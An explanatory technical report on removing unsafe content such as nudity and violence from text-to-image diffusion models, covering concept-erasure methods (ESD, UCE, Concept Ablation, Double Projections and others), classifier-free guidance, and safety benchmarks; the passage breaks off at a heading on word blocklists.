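# Removing unsafe content from diffusion models: concept erasure, lists of banned concepts, and steering

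## How do diffusion models make images, and where can unsafe content be stopped?

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts with random noise and removes that noise in steps until an image remains. Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image are well-known examples. These models learn from enormous collections of web images, so they can depict pornography, gore and hate symbols as well as harmless subjects. Since about 2023, a sizeable research field has developed around removing unsafe content without making other images worse.

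Most of the proposed remedies start by naming what is unwanted. In this literature, a *concept* is anything a model can depict and a method can target, such as nudity, a weapon, an artist's style, or a particular person. *Concept erasure* changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Other methods leave the model unchanged and suppress a list of concepts while it generates each image. A third group of methods tries to work without a list. They learn from examples what separates harmful images from harmless ones and steer generation away from the harm, in the hope of also catching harms that nobody thought to name. The main question in this report is how far the evidence supports that hope, and judging it takes some knowledge of how diffusion models work.

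### From noise to picture

Training starts by spoiling real images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later systems adapted. Take an image $x_0$ and a step number $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mix in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ follows a fixed schedule, from close to 1 at the first step to close to 0 at the last, so $x_1$ is an image with a little noise and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. A neural network, $\epsilon_\theta$, predicts the noise from the noisy image and the step number. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce the loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise.

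Predicting noise may seem a strange skill to want. But the network can only tell noise from picture if it has picked up what pictures look like, and that makes generation possible. The program draws pure noise, gets the network's estimate, subtracts a small part of it, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t\,\eta$$

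Here $\alpha_t$ is the single-step version of the schedule ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$s up to step $t$), $\eta$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much is added. Ho and colleagues ran all 1,000 steps, but later systems usually use about 50.

Running diffusion on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran it on compressed images instead. One network shrinks each image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent. Diffusion works on the latent, and a decoder expands the finished latent into a picture. Stable Diffusion's compressor turns a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. From here on, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$.

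The words come in through a text encoder, often the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match images with captions. It converts the prompt into a series of vectors, one per token (a word or a piece of one). The image then picks up information from these vectors in *cross-attention* layers, which compute

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

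where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the network's intermediate representation of the latent, $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt, $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the $W$s are matrices of weights. Each position in the image has a query, and each token has a key and a value. The softmax turns the match between a query and all the keys into proportions that add up to 1, and the position takes in the tokens' values in those proportions. For "a red car under a tree", the positions where the car is forming would draw mostly on "red" and "car". In these layers the words can reach the image only through $W_K$ and $W_V$, which makes the two matrices an obvious target for anyone who wants to edit a concept out.

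### The move from U-Nets to transformers

In the first Stable Diffusion models, the denoising network was a U-Net. It shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again, using convolutions for local detail, self-attention to coordinate distant regions and cross-attention to bring in the text prompt. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, showed that image quality does not depend on this design. Their *diffusion transformer* cuts the latent into small patches and processes each patch as a token with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Their model could generate images only from a fixed set of object classes. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, adapted the design to free-text prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.

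Their version has no separate cross-attention. Text and image tokens form one sequence and every token attends to every other, so the text and image change each other's representations in each layer. *TIDE* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image among the models built on diffusion transformers. FLUX.1 goes further than Stable Diffusion 3 by using one shared set of query, key and value matrices for text and image in some of its blocks, while others keep separate sets, according to *Untwisting RoPE* (2026). A U-Net erasure method that edits text-only matrices therefore has no exact equivalent to edit in FLUX.1. Much of the safety research still concerns the older U-Net design, and *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work on transformers as relatively limited.

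Esser and colleagues also changed what the network predicts. They mix image and noise along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity $\epsilon-x_0$. This change is fairly minor because simple algebra converts a velocity into a noise estimate and back.

### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a model tends to follow its prompt rather loosely. The standard cure is *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they replace the condition at random with an empty one, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At every generation step the program then makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

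$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

- $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, and $c$ is the encoded prompt.
- $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt.
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$ and $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$ are the noise predictions with and without the prompt.
- $s$ is the guidance scale.
- $\tilde\epsilon$ is the combined noise estimate, which the program uses in place of the ordinary prediction when it removes noise from $z_t$.

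With $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $s=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $s=7.5$ the program uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far above both predictions. A large $s$ makes images match their prompts better but vary less.

The justification comes from Bayes' rule. The direction that makes the prompt more probable given the image equals the direction that makes the image more probable given the prompt, minus the direction that makes the image more probable in general. The bracket estimates this difference. Ho and Salimans call this an inspiration because, with real networks, there may be no classifier whose gradient equals the bracket.

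The formula can also push an image away from a concept. For example, encoding "nudity" in place of the user's prompt and flipping the sign pushes the image away from nudity. Many safety methods are variations on this technique.

### Why unsafe concepts end up in the model

The first Stable Diffusion models were trained on LAION-5B. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) recounts that the dataset's makers collected 5.86 billion image links and their descriptions from archived web pages with little selection. Researchers later found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. LAION had annotated potentially inappropriate images so that users could exclude them, but *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) points out that Stable Diffusion's developers kept them in.

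Training rewards the network for matching whatever images appear with a caption on the web, including unwanted ones. Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 images in the dataset closest to the phrase "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90% of them, against an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then gave Stable Diffusion the same kind of phrase for each country, with no sexual words in any prompt. Over 75% of the images for Japan showed nudity, against 35% on average.

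Filtering unsafe images out of the training data reduces unsafe outputs but doesn't eliminate them. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same diffusion transformer repeatedly on datasets that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images. They tested each model on 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them adversarial. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of outputs were unsafe. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% whatever the training data. Removing every image that any of four automatic judges had flagged lowered the 16.6% rate only to 13.6%. A text encoder with safety training brought it to 9.6%.

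A model that has seen no unsafe images can still produce them. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that it combines things it has learned to draw separately, such as people and red liquid. They didn't demonstrate this directly, but inferred it after ruling out mislabelled images, their particular data source and a single removable direction in the text encoder. If this is right, filtering the training data can't fully prevent unsafe images, however thorough the filtering is.

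### Five places to intervene

An unsafe image passes several points on its way from dataset to screen, and engineers can act at each of them.

The earliest place to stop unsafe content is the **training data**. Esser and colleagues ran detectors for sexual content over their data before training. Besides the floor just described, this approach has the drawback that anyone who changes their definition of unsafe content has to train the model again.

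The next place to stop unsafe content is the **prompt**, which a service can refuse or rewrite, for instance with a blocklist of words. This works only to the extent that the wording reveals the unsafe content.

Concept erasure changes the model's **weights**. This is useful for open models because a person who downloads one controls all the code around it, but the file they get contains the edited weights.

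During **generation**, *steering* changes the denoising process without changing the model's weights. The composition takes shape in the early steps, so Schramowski and colleagues wait several steps before intervening when they want to keep the layout and change only details such as blood.

The last place to stop unsafe content is the **finished image**. Stable Diffusion's released code includes a classifier that withholds images it judges unsafe, but an operator can switch it off. When Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts on the website lexica.art that should have triggered the classifier, the site returned the images, apparently without restriction.

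### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether a method uses erasure or steering is a separate question from whether it uses a list of banned concepts. Treating them as one question causes a good deal of confusion about the evidence.

People can tell a method what counts as harm by naming each harmful concept, which is called *concept enumeration* whatever the method then does with the list. They can also give examples, often as *contrastive pairs*, which match an unsafe prompt or image with a safe one that differs from it as little as possible. Xue and colleagues learn their steering from such pairs of prompts. Or they can leave the decision to a *judge*, a person or model that sorts images into safe and unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues cleaned their training data with LlavaGuard, a model that classifies images according to a safety policy. That policy has nine categories, so using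 a judge may only make the list less visible. *Unlisted harm* is unsafe content that isn't covered by any of the names, categories or examples the method received.

The other question is where the method acts: on the weights, or during generation.

Whether a method steers or erases is a separate choice from whether it uses a list of banned concepts. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski and colleagues, leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers the image away from harm as it forms, by adding a third prediction to the guidance formula. But it still relies on a list, a written prompt of twenty terms that starts with "hate" and "harassment" and ends with "brutality" and "cruelty". *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an erasure method called Few-shot Unlearning, which changes the text encoder's weights using four real images of each target concept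 instead of a list. So when a steering method without a list beats an erasure method with one, the methods differ in both respects, and the result alone can't show which difference caused the improvement.

### How researchers measure success

The most common test is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues built from prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched lexica.art for 26 keywords, collected the prompts behind the top 250 images for each, and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts. These cover seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. An automatic toxicity score rates only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, which suggests that word filters would miss most of them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced inappropriate images 39% of the time, ranging from 34% for harassment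 and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

Tens of thousands of images are too many to check by hand, so two detectors count the unsafe ones. Q16 covers inappropriate content broadly. NudeNet looks for nudity, though Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. An image counts as unsafe if either detector flags it. Q16 tends to flag harmless images, and the pair's false-positive rate is roughly 9%, about the score of Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting. Below that level, it is hard to tell from the scores whether a model makes no unsafe images or a few.

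The share of outputs that the detectors flag is the *harmful rate*. Many papers call it "attack success rate" even when, as with I2P, nobody is attacking anything. More troublesome is that the share can refer to images or to prompts. Researchers usually generate ten images per prompt, and some count a prompt as unsafe if any of the ten is. Imagine two models, each with ten prompts and ten images per prompt:

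| | Unsafe images | Rate per image | Rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | all ten from one prompt, none from the others | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | one from every prompt | 10% | 100% |

The two models carry the same average risk for a user who generates a single image. But if the user keeps generating images until an unsafe one appears, model B will eventually produce one for any prompt.

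The gap between the per-image and per-prompt rates is large in practice. For FLUX.1 Dev on I2P, Xue and colleagues report that 24.74% of images were unsafe and 53.97% of prompts produced at least one unsafe image. If every image carried the same independent risk, the second figure would be about 94%, so the unsafe images must cluster in certain prompts. Whether a method appears to work can also depend on which rate is used. In the same experiments, SAeUron, a rival method, lowered FLUX.1 Dev's per-image rate to 21.02% but raised its per-prompt rate to 57.31%.

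A model that produced only grey squares would score perfectly on all of these measures, so papers also report how a method affects ordinary images. The *CLIP score* measures how well an image matches its prompt, and higher is better. *FID* (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a set of generated images with a reference set, using features from an image-recognition network, and lower is better. Neither is very reliable on its own. Peebles and Xie note that small implementation details shift FID, which makes comparisons between papers risky. FID can also differ from human preferences. Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting worsened FID from 14.43 to 18.76, yet users rated its images as good as the originals or better in 63.6% of judgements.

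## How is a named concept erased from a model's weights?

Stable Diffusion's developers first tried to remove nudity by retraining the model on a dataset filtered to exclude explicit images. Training this version, 2.0, took 150,000 GPU-hours, and it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reported these counts and proposed editing the trained model instead, using only the name of the unwanted concept.

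Concept erasure has a different aim from machine unlearning, though people often confuse the two. Unlearning, as Xie and colleagues define it, removes the influence of particular training samples. Nobody knows which of several billion training images gave Stable Diffusion its ability to depict nudity, so erasure targets the concept regardless of which images it came from.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

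Negative guidance can push an image away from a concept, but only while its code runs. Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) trains the network so that its ordinary predictions already include that push.

The derivation starts from the images that the edited model ought to produce. An image should become less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept $c$:

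$$P_\theta(x)\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the edited ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns this fraction into a difference between noise predictions, and the training target is the classifier-free guidance formula with its sign flipped:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

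The arrow means that training pulls the left side towards the right. Suppose again that the original network predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it. Given the prompt "nudity", the edited network learns to predict 0.10 at $\eta=1$ and −0.10 at $\eta=3$, so the prompt now steers the image away from nudity.

Training needs no photographs. At each step, the model being edited partly denoises an image from the prompt "nudity". A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The program combines the two predictions as above and adjusts the edited model's weights to bring its own prediction closer to the result. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one image each time.

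The effect depends heavily on which weights the training may change. A version called ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt's words enter the U-Net, so the erasure is tied to those words. It removes Van Gogh's style when a prompt names him and hardly affects other painters' styles. ESD-u retrains everything except cross-attention, and it also removes traces of Van Gogh from other artists' styles. This broader effect is a defect when erasing a painter's style but desirable when erasing nudity, because many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it.

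On those prompts, ESD-u with $\eta=1$ cut the 796 images to 134, a reduction of 83%. Raising $\eta$ to 10 brought the reduction to 92%, but a classifier's accuracy on the model's pictures of ordinary objects fell by 34%, compared with 7% at the weaker setting. *Obliviate* (2026), which applies a similar target to image generators that are not diffusion models, found much the same trade-off. On Liquid, strengths of about 2 to 3 worked best. On EMU3-Gen, stronger settings erased more but markedly reduced image quality.

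Whole objects were harder to erase than nudity. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten object classes, one at a time, and checked the results with an image classifier. The classifier's average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. For churches, it fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because erasing the concept by name removed a distinctive detail, the crosses, but the edited model still drew the buildings.

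### Concept Ablation

ESD specifies what a prediction should move away from, but not where it should end up. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), working at the same time, addressed this in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Their method, Concept Ablation, has the user choose both a target concept and an *anchor concept* to replace it. For example, "Grumpy Cat" becomes "cat", and "painting in the style of Van Gogh" becomes "painting".

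Ordinary training lowers a model's error on images of a concept, so one simple way to try to erase the concept is to raise that error. When researchers did this for Grumpy Cat, the model produced noisier and noisier pictures as training went on, and it also got worse at generating related concepts.

The version that worked begins with 200 prompts about cats, which ChatGPT wrote, and 1,000 images that the model makes from them. The program then swaps "cat" for "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt and trains the model to make the same prediction for both wordings. Writing $c$ for the target prompt and $a$ for the anchor prompt, the loss is

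$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\lVert\,\text{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a)\big]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\,\big\rVert\Big]$$

where $w_t$ weights the different steps and the average runs over images, noise and steps. The "sg" (stop-gradient) holds the anchor's prediction fixed during each update, so Grumpy Cat moves towards cat and cat doesn't move to meet it. Because the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", some of the change could still spill over. A second term guards against this by continuing ordinary training on the cat images under their original prompts.

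The procedure takes about five minutes per concept. It also works on individual images that a model has memorised. For eight prompts known to reproduce training images, near-copies made up 60.1% of outputs before the edit and 0.3% after.

But the edit covers the wordings used to make it and can miss distant ones. After ablating Van Gogh, Kumari and colleagues could still generate *The Starry Night* by asking for a "starry night painting", so they ablated that phrase too. Lists of banned concepts grow in this way, as people find workarounds that are then added as new entries.

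### Unified Concept Editing

Both of these methods need a training run for each set of concepts. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which computes the new weights directly, without training, in under a minute.

It can do this because it edits only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the two matrices that carry words into the image in cross-attention. Each of them simply multiplies the vector for a token. If $W_0$ is the original matrix, then replacing a concept means finding a new matrix $W$ that treats the target's vector $c_i$ as $W_0$ used to treat the anchor's vector $a_i$, while leaving a list of preserved vectors $p_j$ alone:

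$$\min_W\;\sum_i\lVert Wc_i-W_0a_i\rVert^2+\sum_j\lVert Wp_j-W_0p_j\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line through points. Setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W=\Big(\sum_i W_0a_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j W_0p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_j p_jp_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the space, which a short list doesn't do. *Empty SPACE* (2026) gives a version of the objective with an extra term that guarantees the inverse exists and helps with preservation.

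On the same ten objects, UCE brought the classifier's accuracy on the erased class down to 2.6%, against 12.6% for ESD-u. Accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 79.8%, where ESD-u had lowered it to 63.2%. The order reversed for nudity on I2P. There UCE removed 49% of the nude images and ESD-u removed 64%. Gandikota and colleagues note that UCE behaves much like ESD-x in this test, since both edit only cross-attention. An edit to the way a model reads "nudity" can't do much about prompts that never use the word. (The 64% is itself a warning about comparing papers, given that ESD's own paper reported 83%.)

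UCE was also tested on a list of twenty sensitive terms, running from "hate" to "cruelty", much like the one in Safe Latent Diffusion.

The idea has spread because it requires little of the model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works on any architecture whose cross-attention uses linear projections. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists several methods derived from it, including MACE, which can remove up to 100 concepts, and EMCID, which scales to more than 1,000 edits.

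### A worked example in two dimensions

Real token vectors have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to see what UCE does to words that nobody listed. Let the original matrix be the identity, so that it returns every vector unchanged. The target is $c=(1,0)$, and the edit should send it to $(0,0)$. (In practice UCE sends nudity to the output for an empty prompt, which is not exactly zero.) The one preserved concept is $p=(0,1)$. The formula gives

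$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix maps the target to zero and leaves the preserved vector unchanged, as requested. But it also changes vectors on neither list. For example, $(0.8,0.6)$, which has length 1 and points mostly in the target's direction, becomes $(0,0.6)$.

If this vector represents a synonym of the target, the edit has weakened it even though nobody named it. But 60% of its length remains, and the rest of the network may be able to build the forbidden image from that. If the vector instead represents a harmless neighbour, as a medical illustration might be for nudity, the edit has damaged a concept it should have preserved. Both happen because the matrix multiplies every vector it receives, and nothing in the vector marks it as a synonym or a harmless neighbour.

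Adding the third vector to one of the lists seems the obvious solution. This is what the formula gives:

| What the edit should do with (0.8, 0.6) | Target (1, 0) becomes | Preserved (0, 1) becomes | (0.8, 0.6) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.60) |
| Preserve it | (0.32, 0) | (0.24, 1) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| Erase it too | (0, −0.24) | (0, 0.82) | (0, 0.30) |

Neither instruction works fully, and each one worsens results that were perfect before. Preserving the neighbour restores only half of what it had lost and leaves about a third of the target in place. Erasing the synonym removes only half of what remained of it and weakens by 18% a concept that should have been unaffected. Two dimensions exaggerate the problem, because $(0.8,0.6)$ is an exact mixture of the other two vectors, so the instructions conflict. With hundreds of dimensions, it is easier to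 satisfy them all.

The problem doesn't disappear, though. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proves a general version of it for UCE with a single target. If a preserved vector overlaps with the target by a factor $\lambda$, measured in a way that accounts for the other listed vectors, the edit changes the preserved vector by at least $\lambda$ times as much as it changes the target. In the second row of the table, $\lambda$ is about 0.59, the target moves by 0.68 and the neighbour moves by 0.40.

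Concept erasure therefore depends on how far the model represents different concepts in different directions. Xie and colleagues describe this partial separation as its underlying assumption.

### What makes a good anchor?

Concept Ablation needs an anchor that includes the target or resembles it, though the exact choice among such anchors may not matter much. Kumari and colleagues replaced Grumpy Cat with "British Shorthair cat" and with "Felidae", the whole cat family, in separate tests, and both worked. UCE uses "art" as the anchor for an artist and the empty prompt for nudity. The empty prompt is a natural choice for nudity because nudity has no obvious harmless broader category.

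An anchor can fail if it is too close to the target. When Kumari and colleagues tried to erase memorised images, they asked ChatGPT for prompts describing similar content to use as anchors, but these prompts often produced the memorised image too. Training towards them would have taught the model to keep producing that image. They therefore had to generate more paraphrases, keep the ten that triggered the image least, and filter the remaining copies out of the training set.

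An anchor that is too far from the target does more damage to other concepts. In the UCE formula with one target, the change to every other vector is proportional to the distance between the outputs for the target and the anchor. In the worked example, an anchor at $(0.5,0)$ instead of $(0,0)$ would halve the damage to the vector $(0.8,0.6)$, but it would also leave half of the target. *All but One* (2023) describes related failures in methods that use training. ESD, which has no anchor, tends to turn the erased concept into something unrelated. Mapping a concept to a broader anchor is more effective, but it also alters nearby concepts.

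These results don't establish a rule for choosing anchors. The experiment was small, with two anchors for one cat, and it offers little evidence about violence or hate, where it's much less clear what the harmless version would be.

### Projecting and rotating instead of adding

UCE treats preservation as one goal among several and trades it off against erasure. Zhang and colleagues make it a strict condition. Their method, Double Projections, starts by building the anchor. They pick several safe concepts and project the target onto the space these span, which keeps the part of the target that safe concepts can express. This usually gives a closer anchor than a single word would and so a smaller edit. Then they allow only changes that have no effect at all on the preserved vectors. If $c_\perp$ is the part of the target at right angles to everything preserved, the edit for a single target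 is

$$W=W_0+\frac{W_0(a-c)\,c_\perp^{\top}}{\lVert c_\perp\rVert^2}$$

The added term maps each preserved vector to zero, because $c_\perp$ is at right angles to that vector, and maps the target vector to exactly the shift from target to anchor.

Preserving more concepts leaves fewer directions for the edit. In the worked example, if the edit must preserve both $(0,1)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, no nonzero vector in two dimensions is at right angles to both, so $c_\perp$ is zero and no edit is possible. Zhang and colleagues address this problem by protecting only the most important directions that the preserved concepts share, which introduces a small, bounded error.

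The comparison covers ten object classes, erased one at a time. Lower values are better throughout the table. ConceptPrune removes selected neurons, and AGE is a training-based method from 2025.

| Model and method | Accuracy on the erased class (%) | Drop in accuracy on the other classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 85.9 | – |
| ESD | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| ConceptPrune | 5.7 | 32.5 |
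| AGE | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| UCE | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Double Projections | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| FLUX, unedited | 90.6 | – |
| UCE | 23.9 | 2.2 |
| Double Projections | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Double Projections does better on both measures, and on an Nvidia 3090 graphics card it takes 7.4 seconds, compared with 11 minutes for ESD. Its margin over UCE on Stable Diffusion deserves some caution. Most of UCE's remaining accuracy comes from two classes, and for one of them, golf balls, Zhang and colleagues measured 56%, while UCE's own paper had reported 0.8%. The two tests differ in their details, and a baseline's results can evidently depend heavily on its setup.

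The other classes lose 2.4 points, although a strict condition should prevent any loss. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the text encoder, which adds a signal for each word's position and mixes the words of a prompt together. The vector that reaches the edited matrix therefore always differs slightly from the one on the preservation list.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, object to adding anything to the weights. In a small experiment on the $W_K$ and $W_V$ matrices, they found that halving all the weights hardly changed the model's pictures of cats. A slight rotation of the whole matrix turned the cats into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the images. They conclude that a concept's meaning lies mainly in the direction of the columns, and that image quality depends on the angles between them. An additive edit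 disturbs the columns' directions, angles and lengths.

Their method multiplies the old matrix by a rotation instead (strictly an orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect):

$$W=PW_0,\qquad P^{\top}P=I$$

The best $P$ has a closed-form solution known since the 1960s. One forms a matrix that pairs current outputs with desired outputs, computes its singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and takes $P=UV^{\top}$. A rotation preserves lengths, so it can change the target's direction but cannot send $(1,0)$ to zero as UCE did in the worked example. With many targets, matching each to its own anchor creates conflicts, so the method works with the whole subspace that the targets span.

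Sun and colleagues erased five everyday classes, including airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method reduced recognition of the erased class from 98.1% to 4.6% on average, while recognition of the other classes stayed at 98.7%. Recognition of the erased class fell to 8.3% with MACE, 14.0% with UCE and 16.2% with ESD. Concept Ablation barely worked, leaving it at 97.7%.

The results for nudity are less one-sided. Sun and colleagues used I2P prompts and counted nude images with NudeNet. The rate was 52% for the unedited model, 24% for UCE and 11% for their own method. Adding a stage that searches for ways around the edit and blocks them lowered their rate to 5%. STEREO and AdvUnlearn, which train against such attacks, had rates of 1% and 4%, but their images matched ordinary prompts less well. The geometry seems to help most with preserving the rest of the model, and for nudity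 it still helps a lot to search for prompts that the original edit missed.

### Supervision by images

All of the methods so far identify the concept by its name, which misses many other ways of describing it. A model with "gun" erased may still produce a weapon when asked for "a futuristic plasma rifle". *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called TICoE, which uses GPT-5 to write a range of descriptions of the concept. At each training step, TICoE blends the descriptions' vectors in random proportions, so training also covers the region between them. It also feeds the network reference images of the concept, generated by a clean diffusion model. The training target is the same negative guidance as in ESD.

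Li and colleagues used several methods to erase "gun" from a Stable Diffusion model. With ordinary prompts, the model produced a gun 2% of the time after ESD and 0% after TICoE. Under an attack that optimises prompts to bring guns back, the rate rose to 20% for ESD and 36% for UCE, but only 2% for TICoE. TICoE also did less damage to the related concept "camera". On a measure the researchers designed themselves, the unedited model drew cameras correctly 92.5% of the time, compared with 92.1% after TICoE, 68.3% after ESD and 39.7% after Co-Erasing, an earlier method that combines a text prompt with reference images. Cameras and guns have similar shapes and people hold them in similar ways, so using pictures of guns for erasure can also suppress cameras.

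An ablation suggests that better coverage in words contributed more to TICoE's success than the images did. Under the same attack, removing the image component raised the figure from 2% to 16%, and removing the blend of descriptions raised it to 38%.

*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies more on images, using contrastive pairs in which the second image is an edited copy of the first. The edit puts clothes on a nude figure, turns a Van Gogh into a realistic scene, or replaces Taylor Swift's face with that of an invented person, and changes as little else as possible. The network then learns to start from a noisy version of the first image and produce the second.

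The training target follows from the noising formula. Let $z^{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z^{\text{safe}}$ be the latents of the two images, and let $\epsilon$ be the noise mixed into the unsafe one. The noise prediction that makes the denoiser arrive at the safe image is

$$\epsilon^{\text{target}}=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{safe}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(z^{\text{unsafe}}-z^{\text{safe}}\big)$$

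As the second form shows, the network learns to treat the difference between the two images as noise and to remove it along with the real noise. Xiang and colleagues train this response both with the prompt and with an empty prompt, so that the erasure doesn't depend on words. Another term keeps the model's behaviour on the safe images unchanged.

To erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, VisualErase used 109 pairs. The share of explicit images under standard prompts fell from 35.6% to zero. The edited model sometimes drew clothing and sometimes drew a censor-style blur over the body. UCE and MACE, which don't use the pairs, also reached zero on these prompts. However, an attack that recovers concepts without using text succeeded 41.5% of the time against UCE and never against VisualErase.

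Someone still has to choose the target concept before making the pairs. For nudity, the NudeNet detector determines which parts of the picture to cover, so its categories help define what counts as nudity. Training on clothed and unclothed bodies provides no information about gore.

### Erasure in diffusion transformers

FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention for UCE and similar methods to edit, so Zhang et al. and Sun et al. instead edit embedding layers, which process the text before it joins the image. This also helps Double Projections, because position signals no longer interfere at that point. Editing these layers worked better for some methods than for others. In the table above, churches were still recognisable 63% of the time and golf balls 76% after UCE, compared with 12% and 1% after Double Projections.

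Zhang and colleagues excluded ESD from the FLUX comparison because ESD works with predicted noise and FLUX predicts a velocity. This obstacle looks practical rather than fundamental. Velocities convert simply into noise estimates, so the negative guidance formula keeps the same form if velocities replace the noise predictions. Finding out which of a transformer's weights to train would still take experiments.

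Gao, Lu and colleagues designed EraseAnything (2025) for rectified flow transformers, which include FLUX.1. The FLUX figures in the table cover ten harmless objects, such as golf balls, so they are weak evidence about erasing violence or sexual content.

### Training against a classifier

ForceForget (2026) trains the weights against an image classifier's score of the model's pictures. This score partly replaces the word vector that ESD and UCE rely on. In principle, the classifier can penalise an unsafe picture regardless of the prompt's wording. But the training still starts from a handful of named prompts, and the classifier can only score the pictures those prompts produce.

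## How do lists of banned concepts work while an image is being generated?

A company that runs an image generator as a service can enforce a list of banned concepts without editing the model, because every prompt passes through the company's own code. The crudest methods check for banned strings of letters. More refined methods check for banned meanings, so they can catch unlisted wordings of a banned concept. Catching kinds of harm that aren't on the list is a separate, harder problem.

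### Word blocklists

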